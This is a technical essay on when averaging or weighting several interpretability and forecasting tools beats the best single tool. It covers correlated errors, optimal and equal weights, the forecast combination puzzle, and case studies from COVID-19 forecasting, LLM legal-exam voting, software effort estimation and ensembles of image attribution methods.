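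Different tools may have biases that partly cancel. Suppose a patch changes an activation *x* from 1 to 3, and the model's output is *x*². The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. Attribution patching estimates it by multiplying the change in *x* by a slope. The slope at the start is 2, which gives 2 × 2 = 4, and the slope at the end is 6, which gives 2 × 6 = 12. Repeating either calculation gives the same wrong number, but the average of the two estimates is exactly 8. The errors cancel completely here because the curvature is constant, but in a real network they would usually cancel only partly. The refinement of attribution patching described earlier, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, uses the same effect.

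Two tools that both used the slope at the start would share the bias, even if they came from different papers. Tools may also depend on the same baseline input or sample of prompts. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between two experts depends most on how strongly the pieces of information they use are correlated. An expert's training and choice of method can add to the overlap.

Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, averaged estimates that one human expert made using several methods, and estimates from several experts. Adding methods and adding experts could each improve accuracy, with diminishing returns.

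Asking a language model the same question under different personas falls between repeating a run and using a different tool. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, asked three models which of two stories was more similar to a third. Each model answered under 31 personas, which are short role instructions such as "tour guide" or "literary critic". Single personas were right on about 69%, 72% and 57% of the items on the three models, and a majority vote of all 31 reached 74.3%, 74.5% and 60.8%. Pooling all 93 votes raised accuracy to 75.8%, although a third of the votes came from the weakest model. This is 1.3 points above the best one-model vote, a difference of only two or three items on the 200-item test.

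The same experiment also compared personas that have an explicit method of interpretation, such as the literary critic, to everyday characters. The personas with a method were slightly less accurate individually (71.0% against 71.7%), but their errors were less correlated (0.388 against 0.461) and their vote was more accurate (76.0% against 75.3%). This is what the theory predicts, but again the difference is only one or two stories. On one of the models, the vote of all 31 personas scored 74.5%, the same as the best single persona, a "high school student".

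### A combined forecast of COVID-19 deaths

Measuring how much correlated errors limit the gain from combining methods requires true values, which are easier to find outside interpretability. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a university laboratory collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research teams and published a combined forecast. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared these forecasts with the deaths that states later reported. The comparison covered all 50 states over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, and included forecasts of one to four weeks ahead.

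Cramer and colleagues divided each model's mean absolute error by that of a simple baseline, which assumes that next week's deaths will equal last week's, and adjusted for the difficulty of the forecasts each model had made. The combined forecast had a relative error of 0.66, compared with 0.67 for the best individual model and 0.87 for the median model. Combining the forecasts therefore improved greatly on the typical model but hardly at all on the best one. The difference of 0.01 may not mean much, since the teams forecast different weeks and places, and Cramer and colleagues warn that correlated errors across weeks and locations make rigorous comparison difficult.

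Dudley and Eisenberg attribute the small gain largely to correlated errors. They calculate that 28 unbiased models with independent errors would have had a combined relative error of about 0.03, even if each had a relative error of 0.95 alone. This figure is too low because they divide 0.95 by 28. Averaging independent errors divides their *variance* by 28, so the typical error falls by a factor of √28, or about 5.3, to about 0.18. The 28 models also include the baseline and the combined forecast itself, but this makes little difference to the result. Their argument still holds, because 0.18 is far below 0.66.

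Dudley and Eisenberg also measured the error correlation on a subset of the models and found an average of about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups, the average within groups rose to 0.82, and many pairs exceeded 0.95. With a correlation of 0.60, 28 models are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones under the formula. This would reduce the median model's error from 0.87 to about 0.68, close to the observed 0.66. Some of this agreement may be luck, because they measured the correlation on forecasts of cases, not deaths, and compared pairs of models over different periods. The formula also assumes equally accurate, unbiased models and a plain average, whereas from July 2020 onwards the combined forecast used the median of the submissions.

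Shared data probably explains part of the correlation, since nearly all the models used reported case numbers as an input. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and the combined forecast did the same. Taking the median or average of the forecasts can't remove an error that most of them make in the same week.

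The combined forecast was useful because nobody knew in advance which model would be best. It was the only one to beat the baseline in every location, and more than 75% of its predictions ranked in the top half, though it ranked first less often than any other model. The CDC's combined influenza forecasts did less well against the best models, ranking second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022, according to Dudley and Eisenberg.

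### A majority vote on Colombian law

In the COVID-19 study, the combination roughly matched the best model. It did clearly worse than the best model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 language models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, each with four options. The models had no internet access and answered each question once. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the questions right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, or about 19 fewer questions. Four models beat the vote, but the vote was much better than the average model, which scored 74.6%.

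Manrique and colleagues attribute the result to correlated errors. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models also tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. There were 95 questions that all 15 models answered correctly, but if their errors had been independent, models with these accuracies would all have been right on only about three. Some questions were hard for every model for the same reason, such as relying on a document missing from the prompt or on a recent court ruling.

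The vote lost to the best model because the weaker models had most of the votes and often made the same mistakes. The models' accuracy ranged widely, from 57.7% to 90.5%. If all the models' errors had been independent, a majority of these 15 models would have been right on roughly 98% of the questions, well above the best model. Even with correlated errors, a vote that reached 84.3% would have beaten every model if each had scored 74.6%. The variance formulas don't apply directly here, since each answer is either right or wrong, but the two causes, correlated errors and unequal accuracy, are the same as in the two-tool threshold.

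The study also illustrates why agreement is a poor measure of error correlation. The four most accurate models gave the most similar answers. The best two scored 90.5% and 86.9%, so they must have agreed on at least 77% of the questions, even if they were never both wrong on the same one.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answer but that no unsupervised rule for combining them can recover it. Both parts of this claim go beyond the evidence. With four options, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right on 98.7% of the questions, so the 98.4% figure is little evidence of what the models know. The only combination rule they report testing is a majority vote with equal weights. Giving the stronger models more weight might have done better, but it would have required a way to tell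 which models were stronger.

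## How to weight the tools

A plain average gives the weakest tool as much influence as the best one. An average that gives the better tools more weight can be more accurate than the best single tool, even when a plain average is not. The scores first need to be on a common scale, and calculating good weights requires labelled cases, whose true values the user knows.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

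Scores in different units may not measure the same thing. If a loan model's output rises by 0.001 for every dollar of income, the plain gradient for income is 0.001, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives an income of $50,000 a score of 50. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant cannot convert the gradients to Integrated Gradients scores, because each feature needs its own factor. The user has to multiply each gradient by the difference between that feature's value and its baseline before averaging.

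Averaging scores can also hide an effect if some tools report its direction and others report only its size. If one tool scores age at −0.4 and another, which drops the sign, scores it at 0.4, the average is zero even though both found the same effect. The direction of each probe's scores also needs checking, since one probe may give high values to true statements and another to false ones.

The remaining step is normalisation, which converts each tool's scores to a common scale. Suppose tool A scores income, age and debt at 36, 35 and 29, while tool B scores them at 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The table shows the average of the two tools' scores under four treatments. A z-score is a score's distance from that tool's mean, measured in standard deviations.

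| Normalisation | Income | Age | Debt | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 17.9 | 15.0 | income |
| Each tool's scores sum to one | 0.230 | 0.375 | 0.395 | debt |
| z-scores | −0.26 | 0.47 | −0.21 | age |
| Ranks (1 is highest) | 2 | 2 | 2 | three-way tie |

Without normalisation, tool A determines the result because its scores are larger. When each tool's scores are scaled to sum to one, tool A's are nearly equal (0.36, 0.35 and 0.29), so tool B determines the result. Z-scores give both tools the same spread, and age has the highest combined score because it is near the top for both. Ranks ignore the gaps between scores, and the two tools rank the features in exactly opposite orders.

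Normalisation is therefore a form of weighting, even if the user takes a plain average afterwards. Whether z-scores are appropriate depends on why tool A's scores are so close together. They exaggerate trivial differences if the three features really matter about equally, but correctly remove the offset if tool A adds a constant to every score.

Signed scores can nearly cancel when summed. For example, scores of 5, −4 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, so dividing by their sum would make them ten times larger. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values avoids this. Subtracting the mean, as z-scoring does, moves the zero point, so a feature with no effect may get a negative score.

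### The best weights for two tools

In 1969, Bates and Granger published a method for finding the weights that minimise the error of a combined forecast. In *Combining forecasts* (1989), Clemen credits them and Reid, working at about the same time, with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally. The same mathematics applies to any tools that measure the same quantity.

Suppose two tools are unbiased. Let *s*₁ be the standard deviation of the better tool's errors, *s*₂ that of the worse tool's errors, and *ρ* their error correlation. If the worse tool gets weight *w* and the better tool gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the weighted average is

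(1 − *w*)²*s*₁² + *w*²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρs*₁*s*₂.

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

*w* = (*s*₁² − *ρs*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*ρs*₁*s*₂).

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two readings, so it is positive unless that difference never changes. The sign of *w* therefore depends on the numerator, which is positive exactly when

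*ρ* < *s*₁/*s*₂.

The worse tool should get a positive weight only if the correlation between the tools' errors is below the ratio of the better tool's standard deviation to the worse tool's. Above that limit, the variance is lowest at a negative *w* and rises all the way from *w* = 0 to *w* = 1, so no average with non-negative weights has lower variance than the better tool alone. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) gives the same condition for both weights to lie between zero and one.

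If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the limit is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

| Error correlation | Best weight for the worse tool | Standard deviation with the best weights | Standard deviation of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 0.88 | 1.22 |

For these two tools, the plain average improves on the better tool only if the correlation is below 0.25. The best weights improve on it at any correlation below 0.67, but the gain is small over most of the added range. At a correlation of 0.5, the best-weighted average has a standard deviation less than 2% below the better tool's.

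A simpler rule is to ignore the correlation and weight each tool by the inverse of its error variance, which here gives the worse tool a weight of 0.31. The resulting average is more accurate than the better tool alone only if the correlation is below 0.48.

For more than two tools, let Σ be the matrix with the tools' error variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere, and let **1** be a column of ones. The best weights are

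**w** = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**),

and the variance of the combination is 1/(**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**). This is never larger than the best tool's variance. If the tools are biased, the same formula minimises the mean squared error once the average products of the tools' errors replace the variances and covariances.

The formula automatically accounts for families of similar tools. In the earlier example with three gradient methods and one perturbation method, it gives the perturbation method a weight of 0.48 and each gradient method a weight of 0.17. The variance is then 0.583*s*², almost exactly the same as with the two-stage average. The two-stage average requires the user to know which tools belong together, but not to estimate any weights.

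### Negative weights

When the correlation between the two tools' errors is 0.9, the best weights in the table are 1.64 for the better tool and −0.64 for the worse one. The negative weight helps because the worse tool's reading can be used to estimate and cancel the error the two tools share. In the extreme case, the worse tool's error is always exactly 1.5 times the better tool's. Three times the better reading minus twice the worse one then equals the true value, because the errors cancel (3 × 1 − 2 × 1.5 = 0).

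This works only if the user knows the correlation accurately. Suppose the user believes it is 0.9 and applies the weights 1.64 and −0.64, but the true correlation is 0.7. The standard deviation of the combination is then 1.18 instead of the expected 0.88, so the better tool alone would have been more precise. If the true correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.42, almost as large as the worse tool's.

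Negative weights can put the combined value outside the range of the readings. For example, readings of 10 and 12 could combine to 8.7. The guarantee that an average does no worse than the typical tool also no longer applies.

Many methods therefore forbid negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) explains that for unbiased forecasts this has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances before calculating unrestricted weights. For the two tools with a correlation of 0.9, it is equivalent to lowering their covariance from 1.35 to 1.00 and the worse tool's variance from 2.25 to 1.55, which gives the worse tool a weight of zero. The user gives up a possible gain to protect against a badly estimated correlation.

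### Why equal weights often beat estimated ones

Weights chosen to be optimal often do worse than equal weights in practice, although in theory the optimal weights can't do worse. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the empirical performance of Bates and Granger's weights as poor.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to the error in estimating weights from a limited number of past cases, which equal weights avoid. They also support the common advice to ignore the correlations between errors when estimating weights, because estimating those correlations adds noise. They point out that in one well-known example of the puzzle, the advantage of equal weights was too small to matter in practice.

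Claeskens and colleagues show how the estimation error enters the result. If the estimated weight *w* is independent of the readings on new cases, the variance of the combination equals the variance at the average value of *w*, plus

variance of *w* × variance of (*r*₁ − *r*₂).

The extra term raises the U-shaped curve. Equal weights stay on the original curve, and although they usually miss its lowest point, they may still fall below the lowest point of the raised curve. If the weight and the readings are correlated, for example because they come from the same data, the combination can also be biased even when both tools are unbiased.

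In a simulation, Claeskens and colleagues combined two forecasts of an artificial time series, using 30 observations to estimate the optimal weights. When the forecasts were equally accurate, the estimated weights usually produced an error variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights did. When one forecast was much better, the estimated weights could reduce the variance by about 15% compared with equal weights, from 2.71 to 2.28. However, the simulation's settings imply that the better forecast alone had a variance of 2.32, so combining the forecasts with estimated weights was only slightly more accurate than using the better one alone.

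According to Elliott and Liao (2025) in *Combining Forecasts*, estimated weights beat equal weights only if the true best weights would have a mean squared error sufficiently below that of equal weights. With *m* tools and *T* labelled cases, the difference, as a fraction of the best weights' error, must be more than about (*m* − 1)/*T*.

Suppose two tools have error standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and an error correlation of 0.5. The best weights give a variance of 0.818, which is 1.2% lower than the 0.828 from equal weights. The user needs more than 80 labelled cases before estimated weights do better than equal weights.

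If two tools' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of 0.2, the best weights give a variance of 0.98 and equal weights give 2.80. Weights estimated from a handful of labelled cases are enough to beat equal weights. But the better tool alone has a variance of 1, and by the same calculation, beating it takes more than 50 labelled cases.

Elliott and Liao tested the explanation on forecasts of US economic growth from 1968 to 2019. They formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all made predictions for more than 40 of the same periods. On periods not used to estimate the weights, equal weights beat the estimated ones in about half the groups. The forecasters were similarly accurate and their errors were positively correlated, so even perfect weights would have improved the combined forecast only a little. When they generated random correlations for seven equally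 accurate forecasters, nearly all the possible gains were too small to justify estimating the weights from 100 cases, and 90% were too small with 200.

Interpretability tools probably differ more in quality than professional forecasters do, which favours unequal weights. But the labelled cases needed to estimate those weights are harder to find, except for probes and attribution patching. Estimated weights are most likely to help when there are many labelled cases, few tools and large differences in quality.

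As a compromise, users with some labelled cases can also weight each tool by the inverse of its error variance, or move the estimated weights part of the way towards equality (shrinkage). Elliott and Liao suggest searching for the subset of tools whose plain average has the lowest error on the labelled cases.

In a simulation with 100 cases and eight forecasts, only two of which should have received any weight, this subset method had a mean squared error of 1.53, compared with 1.61 for estimated weights and 1.74 for a plain average of all eight. (No forecast could have had an error below 1 because part of the outcome was unpredictable.) With random correlations, where most forecasts were useful, the plain average had the lowest error at 1.41, compared with 1.45 for the subset method and 1.49 for estimated weights.

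### Other ways to combine readings

The median protects against a few extreme readings. If the true value is 10 and three tools give 9, 10.5 and 30, the median is 10.5 and the mean is 16.5. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest readings before averaging, is a compromise between the two. Both work only if most of the tools are roughly right, so neither removes an error that most of them share. Both are also less precise than the mean when no reading is extreme. For three equally accurate tools with independent, normally distributed errors, the median's variance is about 35% larger than the mean's.

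For attributions, the user would take the median separately for each feature, which can give odd results. If three tools each assign the entire attribution to a different feature, every feature has a median score of zero.

The minimum gives a component a high score only if every tool does, so it makes sense when flagging components that don't matter is the more common or more serious error. The maximum makes sense when the more common or more serious error is missing components that do matter. Researchers have tried both, along with the mean, on the edges of circuits. But as measurements of how much a component matters, both become more biased as the number of tools grows. If the tools' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum of three unbiased readings is 0.85 too high on average, and the maximum of ten is 1.54 too high.

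Rank aggregation combines the tools' rankings of the features, most simply by averaging the ranks. It avoids the problem of comparing scores in different units, but it treats every one-place difference as equally meaningful. In a model with hundreds of unimportant features, the order of most of them may be noise.

Average ranks can also depend on irrelevant features. Suppose two tools rank income above age, and a third ranks age above income. Income has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If two minor features are added, and the first two tools rank them last but the third ranks them between age and income, income's average rank becomes 2 while age's stays at 1.67. Age now has the better average rank, although each tool still ranks income and age in the same order as before.

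Stacking uses regression to predict the true values from the tools' readings. If the tools are trained, as probes are, the regression should use readings from examples the tools were not trained on. Otherwise a probe that has memorised its training examples will get too much weight. Zou and colleagues describe a version that leaves out one case at a time. They also show that adding a constant to the regression can remove bias, even bias that all the tools share, provided it is the same on new cases.

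According to Zou and colleagues, loosening the restrictions on the regression generally reduces bias but increases variance. Stacking assumes that the labelled cases resemble the new ones. Where no true values exist, a faithfulness metric can replace them, but any faults in the metric will then affect the weights. Decker and colleagues use such metrics to optimise the weights separately for each prediction.

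The user can also pick the tool with the lowest error on labelled validation cases. This assumes that the same tool will be best on new cases. If the tools are about equally good, the user may well pick the wrong one, but the mistake adds little error. If one is much better, a small validation set is usually enough to find it, and this is also when averaging does the most harm.

### A test on software projects

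*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) compared several of these rules with picking one tool on validation data. It used four public datasets of completed software projects, in which the true amount of work is known. Three models estimated the work for each project: a regression on project size, an average of the three most similar projects, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. One dataset, Kitchenham, also contains an estimate a person made at the time.

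They split each dataset at random 100 times, using 70% of the projects to train the models and choose the weights, and the rest to test the result. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the logarithms of the estimated and actual effort. The baseline for each split was the single source with the lowest error on the training projects, so it was chosen without using the test results.

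In Kitchenham, the human estimate was the best source every time, with an error of 0.239. All the combinations did worse on average.

| Rule | Weight on the human estimate | Error in Kitchenham |
|---|---|---|
| Human estimate alone | 1.00 | 0.239 |
| Best non-negative weights | 0.90 | 0.250 |
| Bates and Granger's weights | 0.89 | 0.256 |
| Bates and Granger's weights with shrinkage | 0.85 | 0.257 |
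| Inverse mean squared error | 0.61 | 0.318 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.455 |

Equal weighting nearly doubled the error and was less accurate than the human estimate in all 100 divisions, even though the human's errors correlated with the models' errors at only 0.31 to 0.34. The models had three quarters of the weight but were much less accurate than the human, and they added little independent information because their errors correlated with one another at 0.92 on average. Bates and Granger's method gave at least one source a negative weight in 99 of the 100 divisions.

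In the other three datasets, where the sources were closer in quality, every rule reduced the average error, by 1.3% to 8.6%. The 100 divisions reuse the same projects, so they are not independent trials. After Ihsine and Ihsine corrected for this, none of the gains was statistically distinguishable from zero, while the harm from equal weights in Kitchenham remained clear. The correction is conservative, so small real gains are still possible. Each rule also did worse than the single source in 15 to 37 of the 100 divisions of these datasets.

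The pattern roughly fits the explanation of the puzzle, although the differences between rules are also uncertain. In Maxwell, the smallest dataset (63 projects), equal weights reduced the error by 8.6% and Bates and Granger's weights by only 2.8%. In China, the largest (499 projects), all five rules reduced the error by between 1.3% and 1.6%.

Random splits also let models train on later projects and estimate earlier ones. Ihsine and Ihsine therefore split the Desharnais dataset by date, choosing the weights on 58 projects completed by 1986 and testing them on 19 completed in the next two years. Equal weights had reduced the error by 5.8% in the random splits but increased it by 1.6% in this test. The best non-negative weights still reduced it by 5.7%, though 19 projects are too few to show which rule is better.

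## Combining attributions to input features and to training data

The software projects had recorded outcomes that could be used to calculate weights. Without such outcomes, researchers who combine attributions to input features either weight the tools equally or choose weights that improve a faithfulness metric. Equally weighted combinations have usually performed better than the typical tool but often worse than the best one. Combinations with tuned weights have performed better than equally weighted ones, at least on the metrics used to tune them. Attributions to training data are easier to check because researchers can retrain the model.

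### Averages inside a single tool

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are already averages. Both combine gradients from one model, but they take the gradients at different points.

SmoothGrad averages gradients taken at random points around the input. Suppose a model's output is *x* + 0.1 sin(50*x*). The output stays within 0.1 of the line *x*, but its slope, 1 + 5 cos(50*x*), varies between −4 and 6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope averaged over many noisy copies of the input is almost exactly 1. With only 50 copies, the average is typically off by about 0.5.

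Whether this corrects an error depends on how large a change in the input the user cares about. At *x* = 0 the exact slope is 6, which is the right answer for a tiny change, but for a change as large as the noise the right answer is close to 1. More copies bring SmoothGrad closer to the slope of a smoothed version of the model, which may not be what the user wants to know.

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along the line from the baseline to the input, which helps when the output levels off. Suppose the output equals *x* up to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature produced the entire output. From a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. From a baseline of 1, however, the score is 0. Using more points on the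 line doesn't show which baseline is right, because the position of every point depends on the baseline chosen.

Decker and colleagues mention NoiseGrad, which averages gradients over copies of the model with slightly altered parameters. VarGrad uses noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) combines heatmaps from several layers of one network, using GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Multiplying the maps pixel by pixel gave a mean score of 0.63 on the paper's main quality metric, against 0.57 for their geometric mean. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.3. The geometric mean is a root of the same product, so both rules rank the pixels in the same order, and the higher score must come from the stronger contrast that multiplication produces.

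### Averaging five tools on five networks

Rieger and Hansen ran the first well-known test of averaging across different tools. They combined Saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, a version of Saliency that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Their AGG-Mean method averages the five heatmaps. AGG-Var divides that average at each pixel by the disagreement among the heatmaps plus a constant.

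To score a heatmap, they divided each photograph into about 300 segments and replaced them with uninformative filler, starting with those the heatmap marked as most relevant. The sooner the model's output falls, the higher the score. The table compares AGG-Mean with the five tools on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The last column shows the best tool's lead over the second-best.

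| Network | Mean of the five tools | Best single tool | AGG-Mean | Best tool's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 76.9 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 0.1 |
| Xception | 73.8 | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 0.2 |
| Inception | 76.5 | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 0.8 |
| VGG19 | 83.1 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 1.8 |
| ResNet50 | 77.9 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 | 2.4 |

AGG-Mean beat the typical tool by about 3 to 4 points on every network. Its gain over the best tool ranged from 3.3 points on ResNet101 to zero on ResNet50, although Rieger and Hansen write that both averages beat every single method on all five networks. They suggest that averaging helps more on complex networks. The best tool's lead predicts the gain at least as well as complexity does, since the gain shrinks steadily down the table as the lead grows. The theory of averaging unequal tools would suggest this pattern.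 Five networks are too few to choose between the explanations, and a weak best tool is also easier to beat.

The best tool also varied by network. Grad-CAM averaged 78.9 across all five, while AGG-Mean averaged 81.0. This makes AGG-Mean useful to anyone who can't first test which tool works best on their network.

AGG-Var scored between 0 and 0.5 points higher than AGG-Mean. The small difference is unsurprising because the constant in the divisor was ten times the average disagreement. The divisor is therefore only 10% larger at a pixel with average disagreement than at one where the tools agree perfectly, so AGG-Var is close to a rescaled plain average.

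Rieger and Hansen used another test on two simpler datasets of small greyscale images. They blanked out random sets of pixels and checked how well the sum of those pixels' scores predicted the fall in the model's output. Both averages beat each individual tool on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), but on handwritten digits (MNIST) they only did about as well as the best tools. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM did much worse than the other tools on both datasets, so including them probably worsened the averages' results. Rieger and Hansen caution that the test is less reliable for digits, because the images are almost purely black and white and a blacked-out pixel is itself informative.

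Averaging gave a clearer benefit against deliberate manipulation. An attacker can alter a picture almost invisibly so that its heatmap resembles that of another picture while the model's output stays the same. In tests on 100 images, attacking a single tool raised the correlation with the target heatmap by 0.74 to 0.82. Attacking an average of three tools raised it by 0.54, even though the attacker knew exactly how the average was computed. Attacks aimed at one tool also transferred poorly to another, so the errors an attack causes are only weakly correlated between tools, the condition under which averaging works best. Measured by squared distance, though, the average was barely more resistant than Saliency alone.

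### Weights tuned to each prediction

Decker and colleagues calculate new weights for every prediction. For infidelity, a tool's error in one trial is the total score it gave to the blurred region (here a random fifth of the image) minus the fall in the model's output. Let *A* be the matrix of the average products of the tools' errors over all trials. The infidelity of a combination with weights **w** is then

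**w**ᵀ*A***w**,

and a standard solver finds the non-negative weights, summing to one, that make it smallest. This is a quadratic program, and it has the same form as the non-negative version of Bates and Granger's method, with trials in place of labelled cases. Unlike labelled cases, trials are limited only by the available compute. Decker and colleagues prove that the loss from estimating the weights shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√*m*, where *m* here is the number of trials.

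They tested 500 ImageNet images per model, using 50 trials to choose the weights for each image and 200 new trials to test them. For average sensitivity, the robustness metric, they combined up to seven gradient-based tools. For infidelity, they used a partly different set of seven, which included Grad-CAM and two of its variants. Lower is better on both metrics.

| Metric and model | Best single tool | Plain average | Weights tuned to the metric |
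|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, VGG16 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| Sensitivity, AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 |
| Sensitivity, ResNet18 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| Sensitivity, MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| Sensitivity, MLPMixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 |
| Infidelity, DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| Infidelity, ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| Infidelity, MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
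| Infidelity, DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Infidelity, SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average did worse than the best single tool in nine of the ten rows, sometimes narrowly. The best tool was Guided Backpropagation on VGG16 and Grad-CAM on DeiT. The tuned weights did best every time, lowering sensitivity by 15% to 32% and infidelity by 7% to 13% compared with the best single tool.

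Results on four smaller datasets, one of everyday objects and three of medical images, show how much the choice of tools matters. The plain average again had worse infidelity than the best tool on all four. It beat the best tool on sensitivity on three, but the tools compared here did not include Guided Backpropagation, the most stable tool on three of the models in the table. On the fourth dataset, pictures of skin lesions, VarGrad alone scored 0.390 and the tuned weights 0.389, so tuning gained almost nothing over VarGrad, which was well ahead of the other tools.

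The comparison in the table slightly favours the tuned weights because they can change with every image, while the "best single tool" is the same for all 500. A stronger baseline would use the 50 trials to pick one tool for each image. Decker and colleagues found that a tool's weight often varied between images over almost the entire range from 0 to 1, and that the weighting sometimes discarded heatmaps that had obviously failed. Part of the gain may therefore come from choosing the right tool for each image rather than from averaging.

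The same procedure can combine different settings of one tool. Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME that differed in how they divided the image and how few regions they kept. The procedure gave more weight to the versions that kept the fewest regions when the object filled less than a fifth of the image than when the object was large. This adjustment is sensible, since a user would otherwise have to guess the setting in advance.

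Adding more than three tools helped little. On ResNet18, going from two tools to three lowered infidelity from 2.69 to 2.46, but going from three to seven lowered it only to 2.43. Sensitivity fell similarly, from 0.52 to 0.43 to 0.41. The third tool added was Guided Backpropagation, so part of the improvement from two tools to three may be due to that tool's quality rather than the number of tools. In another test, three gradient-based tools had an infidelity of 2.82, three perturbation-based tools had 2.92, and all six had 2.76. Decker and colleagues recommend a diverse set based on this evidence, but the mixed set also had twice as many tools.

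Tuning for infidelity took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per image on one graphics card. Tuning for sensitivity took 8 to 37 seconds, mainly because every tool has to run again on every altered image.

### Tuning and judging on the same metric

Decker and colleagues evaluate their weights with the same metric they used to tune them. Testing on new trials rules out overfitting to the 50 original trials, but a flaw in the metric affects both sets. Sensitivity, for example, is flawed because a tool that produced the same heatmap for every image would get a perfect score.

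Their results support part of the objection. Weights tuned for infidelity had worse sensitivity than the plain average on four of five models (0.644 against 0.596 on VGG16, for example), and weights tuned for sensitivity had worse infidelity than the plain average on three of five. Improving one metric can therefore worsen the other. Weights tuned to both metrics at once did better, beating the best single tool on both metrics for every model in the table.

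Decker and colleagues reply by testing the weights on ResNet18 with metrics not used in the tuning, some of which closely resemble the original ones. When they blacked out regions instead of blurring them, weights tuned on blurring still had the lowest infidelity, at 2.82 compared with 3.14 for the best single tool. This shows that the weights don't depend on the type of filler, but the test still measures how well the attribution predicts the same kind of change.

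A test called ROAD is more independent. It removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest, fills the gaps using neighbouring pixels plus some noise, and measures the change in the model's confidence. A larger fall in confidence indicates a better heatmap.

| Attribution | Change after removing 10% of pixels | Average over nine levels, 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | −3.09 | −9.77 |
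| VarGrad | −2.37 | −9.84 |
| Plain average | −2.21 | −9.57 |
| Weights tuned for infidelity | −2.66 | −9.50 |
| Weights tuned for sensitivity | −3.36 | −10.37 |
| Weights tuned for both | −3.30 | −10.25 |

The weights tuned for sensitivity did best, although they were not chosen for faithfulness. The weights tuned for infidelity, which is supposed to measure faithfulness, did worse than two single tools and no better than the plain average over the nine levels. The sensitivity weights may have done best because tuning for stability gave a large weight to Guided Backpropagation, which was the most stable of the seven tools on this network and the best single tool when few pixels were removed.

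Decker and colleagues are right that, for each metric they report, some version of their method performs best. But a user has to choose a version in advance, and choosing the one tuned for faithfulness would have been a mistake here. Tuning for both metrics was safer.

### Later ensembles and the use of ranks

More recent work often averages attributions without testing whether the average is more accurate. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of how fairly explanations treat different groups of people, takes a weighted average of several tools' scores to make the explanations more stable. It first divides each tool's signed scores by the sum of their absolute values. The weights can come from the user or from an optimisation.

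Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combined the feature rankings from LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a tool that finds rules under which a prediction stays the same. They explained random forests trained on three credit datasets and two health datasets. For each case, they scored the three tools on faithfulness, stability and complexity. A decision rule then combined each tool's three scores into one weight, based on how close they were to the best observed values and how far from the worst. Each feature's final score was the weighted sum of 1/rank² over the tools.

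They conclude that the combination is consistently strong, but SHAP alone had the best average stability in every comparison. With their preferred decision rule, the combination ranked first for faithfulness on one dataset, tied for first on another, and tied for last on a third. They tested only five or ten cases per dataset, and few of the differences in faithfulness were statistically significant. Like Decker and colleagues, they used the same metrics to set the weights and to evaluate the result.

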